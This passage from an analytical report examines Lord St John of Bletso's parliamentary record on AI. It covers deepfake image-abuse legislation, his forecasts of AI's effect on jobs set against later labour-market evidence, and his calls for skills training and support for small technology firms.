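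St John proposed blacklisting offenders through "device fingerprinting and behavioural fingerprinting". The first identifies a phone or computer by its combination of settings, and the second identifies a person by habits such as typing rhythm. Platforms could then block people who returned under new names. This might work on a large social network if the company wanted to enforce it, but it would do little about an app whose business is making these images, or about software that someone runs at home.

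It would also mean tracking innocent people to identify the guilty, and some people would be wrongly blocked. They would need to know that an algorithm had identified them and have a way to challenge it. St John had argued for that kind of notice in 2020 and had objected in 2021 to platforms' unchecked power to exclude, but he did not apply either concern to his own proposal.

Lord Ponsonby, the justice minister, noted St John's point about advertising but declined to back the bill, promising government legislation instead (Parallel Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL] Debate*, 2024). Owen's bill passed its third reading in the Lords on 7 February 2025, the last stage that UK Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL]* (2024) lists. She told peers that by then the government had accepted the bill's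 content in a different form. Ministers put the new offence into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

Ministers were slow to bring the offence into force. In January 2026, after people had used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexual images of women and children, the government promised to do this and to make it a priority offence, which platforms must act against (Parallel Parliament's *Social Media*, 2026). Westminster Brief's *Social Media* records that Clement-Jones asked why ministers had waited despite having "had the power for months". It is now a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to.

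The Grok affair supports St John's argument about incentives. X responded in part by putting the image tool behind a paywall.

### The bills he did not speak on

In September 2017 St John told the Lords he had no time to discuss data privacy, but that there would be "plenty of time to do that on the data protection Bill". Parallel Parliament's *Lord St John of Bletso debates*, which covers his exchanges with the responsible department from 2017 to 2019, shows no speech by him on that bill. The site's other lists show none on the Online Safety Bill, the data bill that fell at the 2024 election, or the bill that became the 2025 Act.

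He also missed an opportunity to return to his 2020 proposals. On the day of the deepfake debate, the Lords considered Clement-Jones's bill on public authorities' use of algorithms, but Parallel Parliament lists only the deepfake speech by St John that day. The bill was the subject of a later ministerial letter, Jones (2025), *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*.

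The 2025 Act was the most important of these bills for the subjects he had raised, since it covered automated decisions and deepfakes. Peers also fought the government over amendments to make AI companies disclose their use of copyrighted work. Because St John did not speak on the bill, only the division lists could indicate his position on its AI, copyright and deepfake amendments. The lists would be limited evidence, because they do not give members' reasons for voting and, as UK Parliament notes, the Lords has no procedure for recording a deliberate abstention.

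## What did he expect AI to do to jobs, skills and British business?

Lord St John expected AI to transform office work within years, and until 2023 he said or implied that new jobs would make up for the ones it destroyed. In his last year in the House he repeatedly asked ministers what they knew about AI's effect on employment. His remedies were mainly training and support for small technology firms.

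### His forecasts, from 2017 to 2023

He made his boldest forecast on 7 September 2017, in a debate on digital understanding opened by Baroness Lane-Fox. Agreeing with Lord Giddens, he said AI would change white-collar and service work as dramatically as the Industrial Revolution had changed manual work. He predicted that chatbots would replace call centres, and that software would replace loan officers and "even accountants, lawyers and truck drivers". According to Parallel Parliament, he said this would happen "in years, not decades". His reasons were that computers had become powerful enough, data was plentiful, and digital channels had become the better way to deal with customers.

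Those reasons explain why a firm could automate a task, but they do not show that it would then employ fewer people. A firm whose accountants work twice as fast may dismiss half of them or take on more clients.

In November 2018 he repeated much of this passage almost word for word, leaving out the part about lawyers. Lord Hollick had raised the fear that new technology would push hundreds of thousands of people out of work. St John answered that there would be "masses of job losses but, equally, replacement jobs will be created" (Parallel Parliament). "Equally" could mean that as many jobs would be created as lost, or only that some would be created. He did not say what the new jobs would be or whether redundant truck drivers could do them.

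By July 2023 he was calmer, telling peers it was "generally accepted" that AI's long-term effect on UK employment would be "broadly neutral", though he did not say who accepted this. He also said AI would never be able to replace humans, but that "humans with AI could potentially replace humans who do not embrace AI".

He did not present this as a retreat from his 2017 forecast that chatbots would replace whole call centres, though it sounds like one. The two forecasts are compatible, because new jobs could match the number lost. But if 100,000 clerks lose their jobs and other firms hire 100,000 engineers, most of the clerks are still out of work. His remark about people who embrace AI suggests that training would protect them. Training would do that only where AI helps someone do a job, because a firm whose software does the whole job doesn't need the retrained worker either.

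### His questions to ministers

On 11 June 2025 St John asked what assessment ministers had made of AI's impact on the job market, and what they were doing to reskill the workforce. The minister replied that both of them were waiting for the government's industrial strategy, which would put digital technologies, including AI, among eight priority sectors. The minister also cited the youth guarantee, which offers people aged 18 to 21 training, an apprenticeship or help to find work. Earlier in the exchange the minister had promised £1.2 billion a year for training young people by the end of the spending review period.

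The minister's reply gave no assessment, and a youth guarantee would not help older workers, such as a 45-year-old accountant. The next peer to speak asked whether the minister could "actually answer the Question", according to Westminster Brief.

He tried again on 13 November, asking about the jobs AI might displace or create and the government's strategy for the transition. Baroness Sherlock called it "a really great question" that was "obsessing most government departments" (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord St John of Bletso and Baroness Sherlock* (2025)). She said the World Economic Forum had forecast that AI would create 170 million jobs worldwide over five years and displace 90 million. But the forecast also includes the effects of other trends, such as ageing populations and the move to green energy, and a world total is a poor guide to Britain. Sherlock mentioned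 a new skills academy and work on apprenticeships, but gave no UK figure.

On 5 February 2026 he asked a narrower question, about the number and type of jobs most affected by automation. Lord Katz replied that every adult could now take free courses in practical AI skills, with a target of about 10 million workers, and that the government had set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit (Parallel Parliament's *Jobs Market Debate* (2026)). Ministers had launched the unit the week before, with advisers from business and trade unions, to monitor AI's effects and advise on when new policies were needed (Markson's *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (2026)).

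Katz did not mention that the government had published an assessment of AI and the labour market eight days earlier, on the day it announced the unit. St John had been asking for one since June. The assessment would not have given him a number, because it lists predicting which occupations are most at risk as one of the gaps in the evidence. Diana Johnson, the employment minister, said in a written answer that the Department for Work and Pensions, where Sherlock was also a minister, had made "no current assessment" of its own. PoliticsHome suspects that the government was modelling the effects but did not want to alarm voters.

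St John made no forecast in these questions, but that doesn't show he had changed his mind. His earlier forecasts came in speeches, and question time leaves little time for forecasts. In November he still assumed that AI would both destroy and create jobs. He was also raising the subject more often. Four of his last eight spoken contributions on TheyWorkForYou are about AI and work, including his January question on superintelligence.

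### How the forecasts have held up

Britain has not had mass job losses. Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*, put the employment rate at 75.4% in July to September 2026, up from 75.1% a year earlier. Unemployment was 4.6%, according to Boursorama's *Royaume-Uni* (2026). Hiring is weaker, with the fewest vacancies since 2014 outside the pandemic, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026). But the small firms behind most of the previous month's fall suggested labour costs were the reason, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Labour market overview, UK* (2026). "Broadly neutral" is therefore a fair description so far, although St John was talking about the long term, and three years is too short to judge that.

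The evidence is less reassuring for particular occupations. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), which Katz left out, says about 70% of UK workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could do or help with. In about half of those jobs, AI is more likely to take over tasks than to assist. Between 2022 and 2025, job adverts fell by 38% in the most exposed occupations and by 21% in the least exposed.

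Another study in the assessment found that the fall in adverts was concentrated in well-paid occupations, with no significant change in low-paid ones, and that adverts recovered after about 20 months. This fits St John's forecast about accountants and lawyers better than his forecast about call-centre staff. It does not test his forecast about truck drivers, which depends on self-driving vehicles.

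It is also unclear how much of the fall AI caused. An occupation counts as exposed if AI could do its tasks, whether or not employers have adopted it. Higher interest rates in the same period also hurt finance and professional services, which are highly exposed to AI. The assessment cites Danish research that found no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours, even among people who used AI intensively every day.

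The best evidence of harm concerns young people entering these occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to others. That estimate allows for shocks to individual firms, which makes a general slump a less likely explanation. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping someone do it, a case St John's 2023 remark about embracing AI does not cover.

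In Britain, the number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024, though the government says it cannot attribute this directly to AI. St John did not foresee a fall in employment among young workers or programmers. He named occupations rather than age groups, and programmers were not on his list.

AI explains much less of the wider problem of youth unemployment. The rate had reached 16.1% when he asked his February question (Elton, *Youth unemployment soars. How to get young people into work?*, 2026). By late November, 959,000 people aged 16 to 24 were not in education, employment or training (Business Quarter, *Youth employment challenges persist despite quarterly improvement*, 2026). Many young people start out in hospitality and retail, which lost 140,000 jobs in a year, according to Vigar. Hospitality has little exposure to AI.

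His timescale of "years, not decades" was right about the technology. According to the government's assessment, the length of tasks that AI can complete by itself in fields such as coding has been doubling about every seven months. But nine years after his speech, Britain still employs accountants, lawyers and call-centre staff. One reason is slow adoption, since only about one firm in five was using AI or planning to. Most of these studies end in 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the delay may not last.

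### What he wanted Britain to do

St John's most consistent request was for better skills in small firms. In 2017 he told peers, citing the trade body techUK, that 38% of small and medium-sized businesses lacked basic digital skills, and he called for a campaign to improve them. (He declared an interest as patron of Citizens Online, a charity that helps people who are cut off from digital services.) In 2023 his "simple answer" on AI and jobs was more upskilling in these firms. The government's assessment supports his concern, as 36% of firms with at least 250 employees had adopted AI, but only 14% of those with five to nine.

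He also wanted more data scientists, and asked in 2018 what the Department for Education was doing to train students. In May 2022 he spoke of concerns about a "massive skills shortage" and asked for more AI apprenticeships. The shortage may have been real, but the number of young programmers has fallen since then, which suggests that training people for one technical job is risky because AI may learn to do it before they finish the course.

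In the same 2022 speech he reminded ministers that the select committee had proposed a growth fund for small AI companies, and asked what they were doing to help those companies expand, especially abroad (Parallel Parliament).

In a debate on science and the economy on 31 October 2024, he called the British and European technology sector "massively underpowered and underfunded" compared with America's. He said Britain's visa costs, among the highest in Europe, had driven talent away, and the country was failing to turn its university research into successful businesses. He added that companies founded on that research had lost much of their equity to foreign investors, while universities kept only 20%. He asked for a taskforce across departments to simplify funding for growing technology firms. Most of the speech was about the life sciences, where he expected AI and quantum computing to help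 find new treatments (Parallel Parliament).

St John regretted foreign ownership, yet he ended by saying that the key was to make the sector more attractive to global capital, and foreign investors normally want equity in return for their money. The 20% figure doesn't show where the ideas went, because British founders and funds could own the rest. His complaint was in effect an argument for more British money for companies that outgrow their first investors. The growth fund would have supplied some, but he did not mention it this time.

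On 5 June 2025 he asked how ministers were promoting co-operation between the public and private sectors on AI. Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, pointed to work already under way. He said that UKRI, the public research funder, helped universities to create companies, and that the AI Security Institute was examining large companies' models (Parallel Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025)).

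### Finance and blockchain

Although he had worked in the City and held posts in payments and digital assets, St John said little about AI in finance. Neither he nor Lord Agnew of Oulton mentioned it when they discussed the Kalifa review of fintech (financial technology) on 27 April 2021. The review had recommended better visas for technology workers, changes to stock-market listing rules and extra support for growing firms (the UK government's *The Kalifa Review of UK Fintech* (2021)). St John welcomed the government's promise of a fast-track visa for skilled people with a job offer from a fast-growing company, and asked how schools would teach financial, digital and business skills. Lord Agnew said that ministers were looking at recruiting more maths teachers, and that he hoped to learn about an Israeli programme that introduces 14-year-olds to cybersecurity (Parallel Parliament's *Kalifa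 Review of UK Fintech* (2021)).

In May 2022 he said fintech companies were using AI to tackle financial exclusion, but gave no example. A lender might use AI to assess people who have never borrowed, based on how reliably they pay their rent. The AI might also repeat the bias in past lending decisions, a danger he had described in public-sector algorithms two years earlier.

He told peers in July 2023 that the use of AI in financial services was "a lot more regulated than any other sector's". Finance is heavily regulated, but mostly by rules that apply whether or not a firm uses AI. A bank has to treat a loan applicant fairly whether a clerk or a computer turns her down. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, said in 2025 that it would rely on its existing rules and planned no extra ones for AI. This fits the light touch St John welcomed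 in his 2023 speech.

His claim is therefore true only in that a bank using AI has many rules to follow. Even then, the comparison with "any other sector" is doubtful, because software that diagnoses disease generally has to meet medical-device rules before anyone can sell it, while a bank can usually introduce an AI tool without prior approval.

He was keener on blockchain. On 18 July 2018, some years before he advised two blockchain companies, he asked whether it would make Britain's aid programme more transparent and accountable. Lord Ashton of Hyde replied that it was too early to say, but that the Department for International Development was testing the idea (Parallel Parliament). A blockchain would make it hard for an official to alter a payment record later, but it would not show whether the goods paid for, such as medicine for a clinic, had arrived.

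### The farewell speech

St John gave his last speech on 17 March 2026, in a debate on the government's spring economic forecast, and about half of its argument concerned AI. He said public bodies spent more than £300 billion a year on goods and services, so that even modest inefficiency could waste tens of billions, and asked how the government was using AI to find savings. (To waste £20 billion, it would have to lose nearly 7% of the total.)

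He then recalled that no member of the 2017 select committee had had "any preconception" of how AI would affect people's lives, though he himself had predicted a revolution in white-collar work that September. He said AI would raise productivity and growth but displace people in administrative, professional and middle-income jobs. He did not assume that the job market would adapt without help, and said there was a need to "act deliberately". He asked for large retraining programmes and incentives for employers to retrain their staff, and warned of a "two-speed economy" without them (Parallel Parliament's *Spring Forecast Statement Debate* (2026)).

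He now thought that the government would have to help people into new jobs. In 2018 he had said that replacement jobs would be created, apparently without any intervention. He did not withdraw his earlier forecasts, and as many jobs could still be created as were lost.

The minister who closed the debate agreed about procurement and pointed to reforms announced that day, but did not say what part AI would play in them. He promised an AI economics institute to develop policies "exactly along the lines" that St John had mentioned. He also cited £2.5 billion for the youth guarantee and apprenticeships (Westminster Brief, *Spring Forecast Statement*, 2026). By July ministers were also promising £187 million for digital skills and a £20 million alliance of employers, unions and young people to redesign jobs (Westminster Brief, *Employment*, 2026). The alliance is for people at the start of their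 careers, not the middle-income workers St John had described.
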